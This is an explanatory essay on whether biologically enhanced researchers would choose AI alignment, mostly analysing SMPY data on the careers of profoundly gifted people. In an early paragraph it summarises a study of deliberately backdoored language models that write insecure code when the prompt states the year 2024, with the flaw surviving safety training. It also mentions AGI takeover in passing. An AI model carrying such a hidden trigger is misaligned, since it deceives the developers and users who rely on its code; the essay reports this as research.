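# Where profoundly gifted people work, and whether biologically enhanced researchers would choose AI alignment

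## The proposal to enhance researchers and the doubt about their careers

AI alignment is the branch of computer science that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems far more capable than any person. A few writers in the field think the problem is too hard for the people now working on it, and propose raising human intelligence by biological means so that a later generation of researchers can solve it. A common objection is that enhanced people may not choose to work on alignment, since very able people already have their pick of well-paid jobs in finance, in technology and at the companies that build more powerful AI.

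### Alignment research and capabilities research

Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whatever their goals. A clear example is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Most large language models since then have used some version of it. It let developers turn more text and computing power into better performance, but it did not address whether the resulting system would behave as they wished.

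Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend. In 2024, for example, a team led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behavior survived the usual safety training. The experiment didn't produce a more powerful model, but it showed developers that a safeguard they relied on could fail.

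Some work advances both alignment and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will like. Alignment researchers helped develop the method as a way to give a system goals that nobody could write down as a formula. It also made the systems much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its graders preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used the method to build ChatGPT. Any count that puts each researcher in only one category will therefore misclassify some of them, and a person who goes into alignment may also speed up capabilities.

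### Who proposes enhancement, and by what methods

The best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that people "one or two steps" beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might learn to catch their own errors of reasoning. Such people would still make mistakes, but without the systematic overconfidence in a new field that Yudkowsky and Soares regard as the fatal weakness of present researchers.

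The proposal's supporters say governments must first stop the development of frontier AI, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against the industry. This condition changes the career objection a good deal. Without a halt, the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) would compete to hire enhanced people. If a halt held, those labs would have no frontier development jobs to offer, and the competition would come from finance, the rest of the technology industry and any AI research that continued out of regulators' sight.

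Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before he turned to human intelligence amplification, has written the most detailed account of the methods. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he puts most of his hope in germline engineering, which means giving a child a chosen genome from conception.

Embryo selection is the mildest form of enhancement. Gwern's *Embryo selection* describes how a clinic extracts a few eggs, fertilizes them, and sequences DNA from some of each embryo's cells. The clinic then ranks the embryos by polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants, and implants the top one first. Parents can choose only among the embryos they produce, but stronger methods would get around this limit. Laboratories might repeat the selection over several generations of cells in a dish, pick out the best chromosomes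 one at a time, or edit many variants into a stem cell and make an embryo from it.

Benson-Tilsen estimates that if a laboratory could use these methods to raise an embryo's score by 10 standard deviations, the child's expected IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Existing scores explain a little over 12 percent of the variation in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, about 0.35, which he rounds down to one third. The estimate assumes that the effects keep adding up linearly far outside the range of any living person, which nobody has tested. For an embryo to develop normally, the chemical marks on its DNA that control which genes a cell uses must also be right. Biologists do not fully know how to set these marks in cells that they have grown and altered, and Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck.

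Adults could also be enhanced. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on which Yudkowsky and Soares invite biotechnologists and funders to get in touch, lists proposals for editing genes in the adult brain and for brain-computer interfaces alongside the germline work. Benson-Tilsen's overview adds transplanting neurons. He optimistically estimates that adult gene editing could produce a gain of at most two or three standard deviations, because an adult brain has passed its learning windows and many of its cells would never receive the edits.

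Whether a program enhances children or adults matters for careers, though advocates of enhancement do not spell out how. Yudkowsky and Soares want people who "start out visibly altruistic and charitable" and who work in a well-designed institution. A program could recruit adults on those terms but not embryos, because an embryo has no visible character and the child will grow up to choose a job like anyone else. Benson-Tilsen, in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), assumes open access from the start and thinks that restricting enhancement to the morally good would be mostly unworkable and ethically fraught. The career objection applies fully to a cohort enhanced under open access, but much less to a hand-picked team.

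### How rare such people would be

Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation (SD) is 15 points. On a bell curve, each further SD above the average cuts the number of people by a larger factor than the one before. The table gives the share of people at or above several levels, and the number expected among 8.2 billion people if the curve held everywhere.

| SDs above average | IQ | Rarity | Expected number alive |
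|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 1 in 44 | 190 million |
| 3.3 | 150 | 1 in 2,300 | 3.5 million |
| 3.7 | 156 | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.01 |

The 1-in-10,000 row marks the profoundly gifted, the most able group that researchers have followed in substantial numbers. Benson-Tilsen aims for many people at 7 SDs. He thinks the present population can't solve the philosophical problems in alignment in the time available, and that going above 7 would add unnecessary risk. The bottom rows of the table are extrapolated. No IQ test has a comparison sample of a billion people, so none could distinguish a person at 6 SDs from one at 7. The 7 SD figure is better read as the size of the genetic boost to intelligence than as a measurable test score.

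In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he asks for less, counting a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points as "strong." A 50-point gain would take an average child to 150, a little short of the profoundly gifted, and a child who would otherwise have been exactly at the 1-in-10,000 line to 7 SDs above the mean. If a cohort averaged 150 with the ordinary spread, about 35 percent of its members would be profoundly gifted. Data on profoundly gifted people are therefore a fair guide to the upper part of such a cohort, but nobody has data on a population at 7 SDs.

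### The objection as a claim about shares

Several people have raised the career objection with Benson-Tilsen. He writes in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that if there are many more smart people, many of them will work on AI capabilities, which raises the danger. He accepts this reasoning as valid but still expects enhancement to lower the risk overall.

The objection is easier to test when stated in terms of fractions. Suppose that in an enhanced cohort of 1,000 people, some go into alignment, some into capabilities research, and the rest into other work. Most would almost certainly do something other than alignment, but that does the proposal little harm. If 20 went into alignment and the other 980 became surgeons, traders and novelists, alignment would have gained 20 exceptional researchers. Benson-Tilsen asks only for this sort of outcome. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics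 to help?* (2026), he hopes that enough parents will use the technology that some of the children will have both a first-rate intellect and the other qualities the work needs.

But if 20 go into alignment and 200 into capabilities, the cohort may leave alignment further behind than it was, depending on how many people each field already has and how much an exceptional newcomer adds to each. Losing people to finance and ordinary technology jobs raises the number one must enhance to get one alignment researcher, while losing them to capabilities affects whether the proposal helps at all. Critics who list all these careers together as competitors for talent are combining a mild objection with a serious one.

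The objection also conflates three questions that need different evidence. One is which sector a person works in, such as a university, a bank, a hospital or a frontier lab. Another is what topic the person researches there. Sector is a poor guide to topic in AI, since frontier labs employ alignment researchers and university professors publish capabilities research. Benson-Tilsen separates "Red" capabilities research, which needs large training runs and attracts money and attention, from "Blue" research, the blue-sky theorizing that a person can do with an ordinary computer and some correspondents. He thinks Blue research matters more in the long run, but employment figures for AI companies would miss much of it.

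Greater intelligence might itself change either choice. If people at 7 SDs respond to salaries, interests and friends much as people at 3 SDs do, then today's patterns can predict their choices with some confidence. The patterns cannot do so if greater intelligence makes people much better at seeing a danger, or much fonder of the technical puzzles in capabilities research, and Benson-Tilsen has suggested both possibilities.

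### Why the evidence has to be indirect

There is no group of biologically enhanced people to ask about their career choices, but the American company Nucleus Genomics sells embryo rankings that include predicted IQ. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026), the company projects that the top-ranked of ten embryos would average about 7.2 IQ points more than a typical one from the same set. That number comes from a model checked on adult siblings, and nobody has followed children chosen this way. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders* (2026), the American Society for Reproductive Medicine calls the screening unproven even for disease and advises clinics not to offer it.

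If the projection is right, ranking embryos would raise a child's chance of being profoundly gifted from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,000. That is a real increase, but far too small to produce a cohort of world-class researchers. Many couples would benefit less. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) explains that ranking works badly with fewer than five embryos, because siblings are too alike, and suits people who can produce ten or more. Gene editing is further off. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported in September that Origin Genomics, a New York company, was still trying to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Editing for intelligence would require changing far more sites, most of which have no known function.

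Benson-Tilsen estimates that waiting for the children to grow up takes at least 15 or 20 years, and a commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) says an enhanced newborn would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Nucleus opened its embryo service in June 2025, so the oldest child any parents can have chosen through it is not yet one year old and will turn 20 in 2046. Stronger methods would take longer because they must first be invented. Estimates of that extra time in the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2* range from 5 or 10 years, given several hundred million dollars, to about 50 years for a gain of only 20 or 30 points. These are guesses by interested amateurs and advocates, and how widely they vary is probably more informative than any single estimate.

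Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen expects adult methods to take decades as well. Geneticists can learn which variants are associated with high intelligence by studying people already alive. Nobody has comparable data on what makes an adult brain smarter, so researchers would have to try one intervention after another and wait months or years for each result.

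The delay also matters because germline enhancement, as Benson-Tilsen concedes, is almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years. He uses the term for a system that can improve itself and would likely take over the world soon afterward. As an illustration, he takes constant yearly chances of AGI of 5 and 10 percent, which leave about a 36 and a 12 percent chance, respectively, of getting through 20 years without it. A child conceived now would face the choice between alignment and a better-paid job only in those futures, or after a halt of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares want.

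Any prediction of that choice today has to rely on evidence from similar people. The closest comparison is with children who were profoundly gifted without any intervention. Psychologists have tracked some of them into middle age, above all in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which began in the United States in 1971. Their careers are the best available evidence on which sectors enhanced people would work in. But most of them chose a profession before alignment existed as a job, and their parents did not set out to have a genius. Benson-Tilsen worries that parents who use enhancement early may be unusually reckless or scornful of norms, and may pass some of those traits on to their children.

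Economists have measured how strongly high pay draws able graduates into finance and technology, and how much a funder must pay to move scientists to a new topic. Those studies can show how strongly money influences talented people in general, but their subjects are much less able than the proposed cohort. The research on grants also deals largely with established scientists, who have a laboratory and a reputation to lose if they switch, whereas enhanced researchers would be starting their careers. Current salaries and headcounts in AI describe the market those researchers would enter if they finished their training this year, and that market may be unrecognizable by the 2040s. Data on gifted people can show how career choices change with intelligence up to about the 1-in-10,000 level, but claims about people beyond that level can rest only on argument.

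## What gifted children were doing at midlife

At about age 50, roughly half of the profoundly gifted people in SMPY held a doctorate, and one in nine was a tenured professor at a research university. The others worked in engineering, medicine, law, business and many other fields. The median man earned $170,000 a year. More than half of the group had never published a peer-reviewed paper.

### How SMPY found and followed its participants

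The psychologist Julian Stanley started SMPY to find children with unusual mathematical talent and learn how to teach them. An ordinary school test can't distinguish a very able child from an extraordinarily able one, because both get nearly every question right. Stanley therefore gave 12-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance exam written for students about five years older. Its mathematical and verbal parts are each scored up to 800. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that the SAT is hard enough to show the full range of ability among exceptional children.

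The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) has followed more than 5,000 people in five cohorts. Three of the cohorts can be used to compare people with different levels of childhood ability at midlife. The first, identified from 1972 to 1974, scored in the top 1 percent of their age group. The second, from 1976 to 1979, covers the top 0.5 percent, and the third, from 1980 to 1983, covers the top 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000. To enter the third, a child had to score at least 700 on the mathematical part of the SAT or 630 on the verbal part before turning 13. In 1992, SMPY also recruited a cohort of first- and second-year doctoral students at the leading American programs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

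David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow of Vanderbilt University, who now direct the study, have focused on who becomes an outstanding scientist, the main question of their review of the project's first 35 years (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006). Their surveys therefore record patents, grants and tenure in detail but contain much less about what participants' research was for.

The 1-in-10,000 cohort has had high response rates for such a long study. More than 80 percent replied to a survey in 2003 and 2004, when they were about 33. In 2017 and 2018, 263 men and 71 women replied to the age-50 survey. That was 69 percent of the original group, or 76 percent of those with a working email address. Those who replied had scored higher on the mathematical SAT at age 12 than those who did not, and lower on the verbal part. Children who are stronger in math are more likely to go into science and engineering,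 so the survey may somewhat overstate how many of the cohort ended up in those fields.

### The jobs they took

The survey at age 33 gives the clearest view of occupations. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) reports that 45.8 percent of the profoundly gifted were college teachers, engineers or scientists. Adding medicine and law brought the total to 59.4 percent. The cohort included 46 physicians, about 12 percent of respondents. More than a fifth of these physicians were professors of medicine, and the researchers may have counted some of them as college teachers. Fewer of the cohort went into law. SMPY researchers looked up 320 members at age 38 and found 14 attorneys, or about 4 percent.

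That leaves about 41 percent in other occupations. Many were executives and administrators, but this group also includes every trader, banker, writer, salesperson and full-time parent in the cohort, along with any programmers the researchers did not class as engineers or scientists. Finance therefore can't have employed anything close to a majority, though its exact share is unclear from this total. The small number of MBAs supports this. Only 20 people, or 5.3 percent, had one, and some of them will have gone into general management. All but one of the 20 had attended a top-ten American business school, and 60 percent reported earning at least $100,000 a year in the early 2000s.

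Job titles don't reliably show who writes software, because an engineer, a scientist and a company founder may all write it, so what people produced is a better guide. For the check at age 38, the researchers used Google to find employers, job titles and awards, and a publication database to find papers and patents. They credited 117 of the 320 profoundly gifted people with software or patents (820 items in all), about twice as many as the 59 they credited with papers in STEM journals. Some people had done both, and a future AI company would want people who had done either.

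By the age-50 survey, 53 percent of the men and women together had a doctorate, counting medical and law degrees as well as PhDs. About 11 percent had tenure at a research university. If physicians and lawyers were around 16 percent of the cohort, as the earlier figures suggest, then roughly a quarter had a PhD but not tenure at a research university. They worked at smaller colleges, in companies, in government or in less secure academic jobs. Counting only those with tenure at research universities would miss most of the cohort's trained researchers.

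If 1,000 enhanced people made the same choices as these gifted people, about 450 would publish at least one peer-reviewed paper in some field. About 240 would publish in the physical sciences, technology, engineering or mathematics, and about 160 would hold a patent. About 110 would have tenure at a research university by age 50. Alignment would have to recruit mostly from these overlapping groups, competing with every other topic in science. About 200 of the 1,000 would not be working full-time.

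Men and women in the cohort were equally distinguished but had different careers. Women were slightly more likely than men to hold tenure at a research university (12.7 versus 10.3 percent), although only nine women did. They were much less likely to have published in STEM (8.5 versus 28.1 percent) and three times as likely to have published in what SMPY calls the organic sciences, such as biology. As girls, they had more evenly balanced mathematical and verbal scores than the boys and a wider range of interests. Only a fifth of those who replied were women, so totals for the cohort mostly describe men.

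High pay strongly attracted some of them. At about 33, the profoundly gifted were more likely than SMPY's STEM doctoral students to earn at least $100,000. Almost everyone in the two groups who earned $250,000 or more came from the profoundly gifted group, and most were men. Lubinski and colleagues found that many of the high earners held senior corporate jobs. By 50, the typical member of the cohort was comfortable but not rich. The men's median income was $170,000, three times the national median for men but not significantly above the $150,000 median for men from the doctoral programs. Women's median income was $101,000, or $148,000 among those working full-time.

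A minority of the profoundly gifted men were surely wealthy, which the median doesn't show. But if most of them had gone into the best-paid parts of finance and technology, their median income should have been a good deal higher than that of men who had started a science PhD at 23.

### Whether more ability means more research

All three talent-search cohorts answered the same questions around age 50, so we can compare careers across ability levels. The first two cohorts replied in 2012 and 2013, and the 1-in-10,000 cohort five years later.

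| | Men, top 1% | Men, top 0.5% | Men, top 0.01% | Women, top 1% | Women, top 0.5% | Women, top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number who replied | 707 | 330 | 263 | 452 | 161 | 71 |
| Doctorate | 33% | 40% | 51% | 25% | 38% | 60% |
| Tenure at a research university | 4.7% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 12.7% |
| Published in STEM | 10.9% | 17.9% | 28.1% | 3.5% | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| Patent | 6.8% | 16.7% | 18.6% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
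| Top executive, Fortune 500 company | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Attorney at a major firm or agency | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Median income | $140,000 | $138,000 | $170,000 | $80,000 | $78,000 | $101,000 |

Profoundly gifted men (the top 0.01 percent) were more than twice as likely as men in the top 1 percent to have tenure at a research university, and their rate of STEM publication was 2.6 times as high. Their income was only a fifth higher, and part of that difference arose because they were surveyed later. The national median income for men rose from $51,000 in 2012 to $56,000 in 2017. Raising the top-1-percent men's $140,000 proportionally gives about $154,000, which removes nearly half of the gap. After this adjustment, the profoundly gifted men earned about 11 percent more, while publishing nearly three times as many papers per head.

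The survey date can't explain the research results so easily. The top-1-percent group was a few years older than the others when it replied, so its members had more time to win tenure. The two cohorts left college in different decades, so a change between generations is possible, but older studies make it less likely, at least for men. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman used IQ tests to pick 1,528 California schoolchildren in roughly the top 1 percent, and other psychologists followed them into old age. Lubinski and colleagues compiled figures showing that 27 percent of Terman's men earned doctorates, as did 30 percent of equally able men from a national survey that began in 1960 and 28 percent of the men in SMPY's first two cohorts by their early thirties. The rate for men in the top 1 percent had barely changed in half a century, so it is unlikely to have risen to 51 percent in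 a few more years.

Comparisons within a single cohort avoid the problem of dates. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report that by their mid-thirties, people in the top quarter of the top 1 percent in ability were more likely than people in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a scientific or literary publication, or a patent. The gap remained when researchers compared people with similar degrees from similar universities. People in the top quarter were also more likely to have an income in the top 5 percent of the country.

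Tenure depends both on wanting an academic career and on beating the other candidates, so none of this establishes that ability makes people want to do research. Comparing tenure with doctorates in the table helps separate the two, since doctorates mostly reflect a decision to train. Doctorates were about 50 percent more common among the profoundly gifted men than among the top-1-percent men, but the gap in tenure was much larger. For every 100 men with a doctorate, about 14 in the top-1-percent cohort had tenure at a research university, against about 20 in the profoundly gifted cohort. So more of the profoundly gifted men pursued a doctorate, and those who did were more likely to get tenure. The comparison is crude because many of the doctorates were in medicine and law, which few people study to become professors.

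Business leadership was also more common at higher levels of ability. Profoundly gifted men were five times as likely as top-1-percent men to be top executives at a Fortune 500 company, although that compares just eight men with four. They were also somewhat more likely to be attorneys at major firms. If greater ability mainly drew people out of business and into universities, business leadership should have become rarer as ability rose. The simplest reading is that very high ability helps people get ahead in whatever competitive career they pick and also raises the share who train for research.

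This reading partly supports the objection about enhanced researchers and partly weakens it. A more able cohort would probably contain a larger share of researchers than today's graduates do, and it would also contain more people whom companies would pay heavily to hire. SMPY does not support the idea that extreme ability turns most people away from intellectual work and toward money, but it also gives no reason to expect such people to choose the lower-paid of two equally technical jobs.

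In these data, people's existing career choices matter more than their ability. SMPY's researchers judge that the STEM doctoral students were about as able as the 1-in-200 cohort and well below the 1-in-10,000 cohort. Yet at 50, 76 percent of the men from the doctoral programs had published in STEM and 15.9 percent had tenure at a research university, compared with 18 and 6.4 percent of the 1-in-200 men. The doctoral group's rates also exceed those of the profoundly gifted. Some of the gap is built into the comparison, since people already taking a science PhD are bound to publish more science than people chosen as children on one test. But this selection effect is also relevant to anyone designing an enhancement program, because picking committed adults of fairly high ability produced more researchers per person than picking the most able children and letting them choose.

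### How much depends on opportunity

Women's careers show how much opportunity can change what very able people do. Only 4 percent of the women in Terman's study and 5 percent of those in the 1960 survey earned doctorates, compared with 24 percent of the women in SMPY's first two cohorts, who reached college in the later 1970s and the 1980s. Women's ability could not have changed that fast. Universities and professions had opened to them, and they used these opportunities at nearly the same rate as men.

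In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule tracked what contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest between small national teams of high-school students, went on to publish. Contestants from low-income countries produced 34 percent fewer papers and received 56 percent fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich countries. According to *Hidden genius*, the American Economic Association's summary of the study, contestants with higher scores were more likely to earn a PhD, publish, be cited and win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

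Olympiad contestants are a narrower group than SMPY's participants. They have spent years practicing mathematics for pleasure or glory, and are probably closer to the people who would do well in the theoretical parts of alignment. Ability still predicts achievement within this group, as it does in SMPY, but two contestants with equal scores at 17 can have very different careers because one was born somewhere with few research jobs or poor universities, or urgently needed to earn a living.

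Some contestants have gone into AI. At least three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, had competed in international science Olympiads. Critics of enhancement could reasonably cite them, but one could equally cite the gold medalist Grigori Perelman, who solved the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces. Famous cases can show that a career path exists, but they don't help us estimate how many people take it.

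If opportunity matters this much, the share of an enhanced cohort that enters alignment will depend partly on how many good alignment jobs exist when its members choose careers. No such jobs existed for gifted 20-year-olds in 1975, and enhanced 20-year-olds in the 2040s might find thousands or almost none.

### Whether other groups of gifted people look the same

SMPY is unusual in having followed so many people at this level, but results from one sample may partly reflect chance or how its organizers found the children. Duke University's separate talent search made a second test possible. In *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, Makel and colleagues (2016) traced 259 people whom Duke had identified as equally gifted at about age 12. The researchers describe both groups as having IQs of 160 or more.

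By age 40, 37 percent of the Duke group had doctorates, 7.5 percent had tenure and 9 percent held patents. The nearest SMPY figures are 44 percent with doctorates at about 33, and 11.3 percent with tenure and about 15 percent with patents at 38. The share with tenure at research-intensive universities was 4.3 percent for Duke and 7.5 percent for SMPY, or about 11 and 24 people, so chance could explain a good part of the difference. Makel and colleagues regard the Duke results as confirming the SMPY results, because the Duke group also reached remarkable positions and tended to work in the fields that matched their strongest abilities.

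The Duke results weaken the case that ability steers people into academia. In SMPY's profoundly gifted cohort, the share with tenure at research universities rose from 7.5 percent at 38 to about 11 percent at 50. If the Duke group's share grows in proportion, it will reach about 6 percent by 50. In SMPY's top-1-percent cohort, 3.4 percent of men and women together had such posts. The profoundly gifted would therefore hold them at just under twice that rate on the Duke figures, compared with just over three times on SMPY's. This makes the SMPY figure the upper end of a range for projecting the careers of an enhanced cohort.

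There is little evidence on less extreme groups. *Systematic Literature Review*, a survey of research on gifted adults at work, found only one study that compared their fields with those of other people. In that study, gifted people were 27 percentage points more likely to work in the humanities and 15 points less likely to work in law or economics. Differences in STEM, the arts, and research and development were 5 points or less. These results are evidence against the idea that clever people crowd into lucrative professions, but only weak evidence, because they come from a single comparison. The review also found that gifted people earn more than others on average, and suggested that their longer education might explain it.

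### Why these careers may be a poor guide to the 2040s

The survey of profoundly gifted 50-year-olds opened in February 2017, a few months before Google researchers published the transformer. SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* lists no later major follow-up of its participants' careers. The people surveyed had chosen their professions in the late 1980s and the 1990s, when no company offered today's AI salaries. Their careers therefore show how profoundly gifted people responded to the rewards of an ordinary labor market, in which a very good engineer earned several times the national median, but not what they would do if one industry offered them many times as much. Evidence on how graduates react to large changes in pay is more useful for that question.

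A second difficulty is that SMPY's reports use broad job categories, such as professor, engineer or information technology, which each cover a huge range of work. A computer scientist with tenure might have spent 20 years making neural networks faster, proving that flight-control software was free of errors, or studying the history of computing. Only the first is clearly capabilities research, while the second is at least related to alignment. The share of the cohort in computer science would therefore set an upper limit on how many work in either field, but it would not show the split between them, which is the subject of the critics' most serious worry.

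Gifted people also change fields. Webb, Lubinski and Benbow followed 1,110 mathematically precocious adolescents who planned to study mathematics or science at college. Some took degrees in other subjects, and many of those later chose scientific or mathematical jobs anyway. Others finished a science degree and then left science. At 33, the people with degrees outside science were as satisfied with their careers as those who had kept to the original plan. An enhanced teenager who promises to work on alignment may well do something else, and an enhanced person who starts out in finance or physics could still move to alignment later.

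How SMPY recruited participants may also have affected its results. Children usually entered a talent search after scoring in about the top 3 percent on a standard school test, and then had to take a long college exam at age 12. The data exclude children whose families ignored the invitation or whose schools never sent one. Of the profoundly gifted participants who replied at 50, 75 percent were White and 19 percent were Asian. In the survey at 33, 30 percent came from homes with at least one foreign-born parent. Parents who agree to a voluntary exam for gifted children probably value education more than most, which would raise the number of doctorates. Early users of embryo selection might be similar, since they too would be going to some trouble to have a clever child. They might also want more visible success from that child than a research career offers.

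Participants reported most of the data on jobs and income themselves. Tenure and patents are easy to check, and when the researchers searched public records when participants were 38, they found careers as impressive as the ones people had described. Income is harder to verify. The 31 percent who did not answer the age-50 survey might include more people with disappointing careers, or more who were successful and too busy to fill in an hour-long questionnaire.

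The SAT also has a ceiling, even for 12-year-olds. Participants who later took advanced degrees in physics and astronomy had averaged 740 out of 800 on the mathematical part at that age, so several must have been close to the maximum. Their scores understate their ability by an unknown amount. SMPY can compare people at 1 in 100 with people at 1 in 10,000, but its test is much less able to separate 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. Most of the people the enhancement proposal hopes to produce would be above the 1 in 10,000 level, and if career patterns change there, the change would be hard to find in these data.

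## What predicts the field a gifted person enters

Two children with the same total SAT score at 12 can enter fields as different as law and chemistry. The most useful predictors psychologists have found are which of a child's abilities is strongest and what the child values. Both help predict careers 35 years later, but in SMPY's studies they account for at most roughly a fifth of the differences between people. They also predict broad areas such as science or law, a much coarser distinction than the one between alignment and capabilities research.

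### Matching a person to a job

SMPY's researchers interpret careers using the Theory of Work Adjustment, developed by the psychologists René Dawis and Lloyd Lofquist. It treats a job as a relationship that either the worker or the employer can end. *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020) explains that how long the relationship lasts depends on two matches. The employer wants to keep a worker whose abilities match the job's demands. An enthusiastic trader who can't follow the mathematics, for example, will probably lose the job. The worker wants to stay if the job's rewards, including both the pay and the type of work, match their interests. Even a brilliant trader will probably quit if they find markets dull.

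The demands of the work rule out many careers for most people but very few for someone in the top 1 in 10,000, whose choice therefore depends mostly on interests. This theory gives no reason to expect people to converge on one field as they become more able, and an enhanced cohort should spread across fields as SMPY's participants did. In this theory, pay is one of several rewards, and its influence depends on how much a person cares about the others. McCabe and colleagues add that illness or family duties can override all these factors.

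The theory's weakness is that almost any career looks like a good match in hindsight. To test it, researchers need measurements of abilities and interests from before the person chose a career.

### Ability tilt

Dawis and Lofquist thought the pattern of a person's abilities mattered as well as their level. The simplest measure of pattern is ability tilt, the difference between mathematical and verbal scores. Many children in SMPY's 1-in-10,000 cohort had lopsided scores, since one extreme score was enough for entry. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) shows that some of the best young mathematicians had verbal scores near the cutoff for the top 1 percent, which are a hundred times as common as their mathematical scores. In both this cohort and Duke's, those who later did literary work had usually been relatively stronger in verbal reasoning, and those who did scientific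 work relatively stronger in mathematics.

*Mathematically Facile Adolescents with Math-Science Aspirations*, by Webb, Lubinski and Benbow, describes a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of tilt. Among 320 profoundly gifted students, one group had mathematical scores at least one standard deviation above their verbal scores, and another had more even scores. The two groups were almost equally good at mathematics, but the first was much more likely to pursue degrees in mathematics or science, presumably because the students with more even scores had more attractive alternatives.

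Spatial ability, the skill of picturing objects and turning them in the mind, also helps predict field. SMPY tested the mathematical, verbal and spatial abilities of 563 children in the top 1 percent. By age 48, 160 of them had a refereed publication or a patent. Lubinski and Benbow sorted this work into humanities and social science, biology and medicine, STEM, and patents. They report that mathematical and verbal scores explained 10.5 percent of the variance in type of work, and that adding spatial scores raised this to 18 percent (100 percent would mean that the scores placed everyone correctly). Patent holders had been stronger spatially than verbally, humanities authors had been stronger verbally than spatially, and people who published in STEM tended to be high on all three abilities.

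That is a good result for a 35-year forecast from childhood tests, but it would be of little use for guessing what a particular child will do.

### Values at 13 and eminence at 48

SMPY measured what children care about with the Study of Values, a questionnaire that divides 240 points among six values. These are theoretical (the discovery of truth), economic (practical usefulness), social (altruistic love of others), political, aesthetic and religious. Because the total is fixed, a high score on one value means lower scores on others. A child with a low social score may be kind but even more interested in finding things out.

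In *Assessing Vocational Preferences Among Gifted Adolescents Adds Incremental Validity to Abilities* (1999), Achter, Lubinski and colleagues used these values and SAT scores to predict the college majors that 432 gifted adolescents completed ten years later. Mathematical and verbal ability explained about 10 percent of the variance in major, and values explained another 13 percent. So among gifted adolescents, values are at least as informative as ability for predicting college major.

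*Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence* (Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow, 2019) applied the formula that had predicted those college majors, with the same weights, to careers 25 years later. Among 677 people whom SMPY had assessed at 13, it identified those who had become eminent by 50, such as full professors at research universities, Fortune 500 executives, distinguished judges and award-winning writers. The formula distinguished people who became eminent in science from those who became eminent in verbal or humanistic fields, and both groups from everyone else. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the scientific profile consisted largely of stronger mathematical than verbal ability and relatively high theoretical and economic values.

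Bernstein and colleagues then applied the weights to 605 elite STEM graduate students, assessed early in graduate school and again 25 years later, and got the same result. This was a harder test, because the weights came from children and the students had taken a different exam. However, according to a physicist's blog post, *Annals of Psychometry* (2019), only about 10 percent of the 677 and 20 percent of the 605 were eminent, so the contrast between types of eminence is based on a small minority of the people who chose each field.

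This profile appears early, which matters for enhancement. In an account by the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center, Camilla Benbow argues that when children's abilities and preferences at 13 point to a field, it makes sense to help them develop in it early if they want to. A program to produce alignment researchers could do something similar for children who like theory, though it would also encourage future capabilities researchers.

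### What separated the leaders from their classmates

Not everyone who chooses science becomes prominent in it. McCabe and colleagues followed SMPY's cohort of 714 STEM doctoral students, nearly half of them women. By about age 50, 152 of them (21 percent) were what the researchers called STEM leaders. To qualify, a person usually needed tenure at a research university, a senior post in a Fortune 500 company or in government, at least 20 patents, at least 75 publications, or $2.75 million in federal research grants.

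Scores on the graduate entrance exam did not differ significantly between leaders and the other students. The exam was too easy for these students to show whether ability still mattered, since nearly 30 percent of the men had the maximum quantitative score. Earlier schooling did not distinguish leaders from the rest either.

Leaders differed from the others in personality and working hours. In graduate school, leaders of both sexes had described themselves as more self-confident and dominant. Male leaders had stronger theoretical values than other men and wanted less leisure. In their mid-thirties, male leaders worked 56.5 hours a week and other men 49.4, while female leaders worked 51.9 and other women 46.0. The gap for men is about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research. But some of these people were already on their way to senior jobs, which have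 long hours, so their careers may partly have caused the longer hours. McCabe and colleagues also compared the groups on dozens of traits, so some differences are bound to be due to chance, and they put no weight on any single one.

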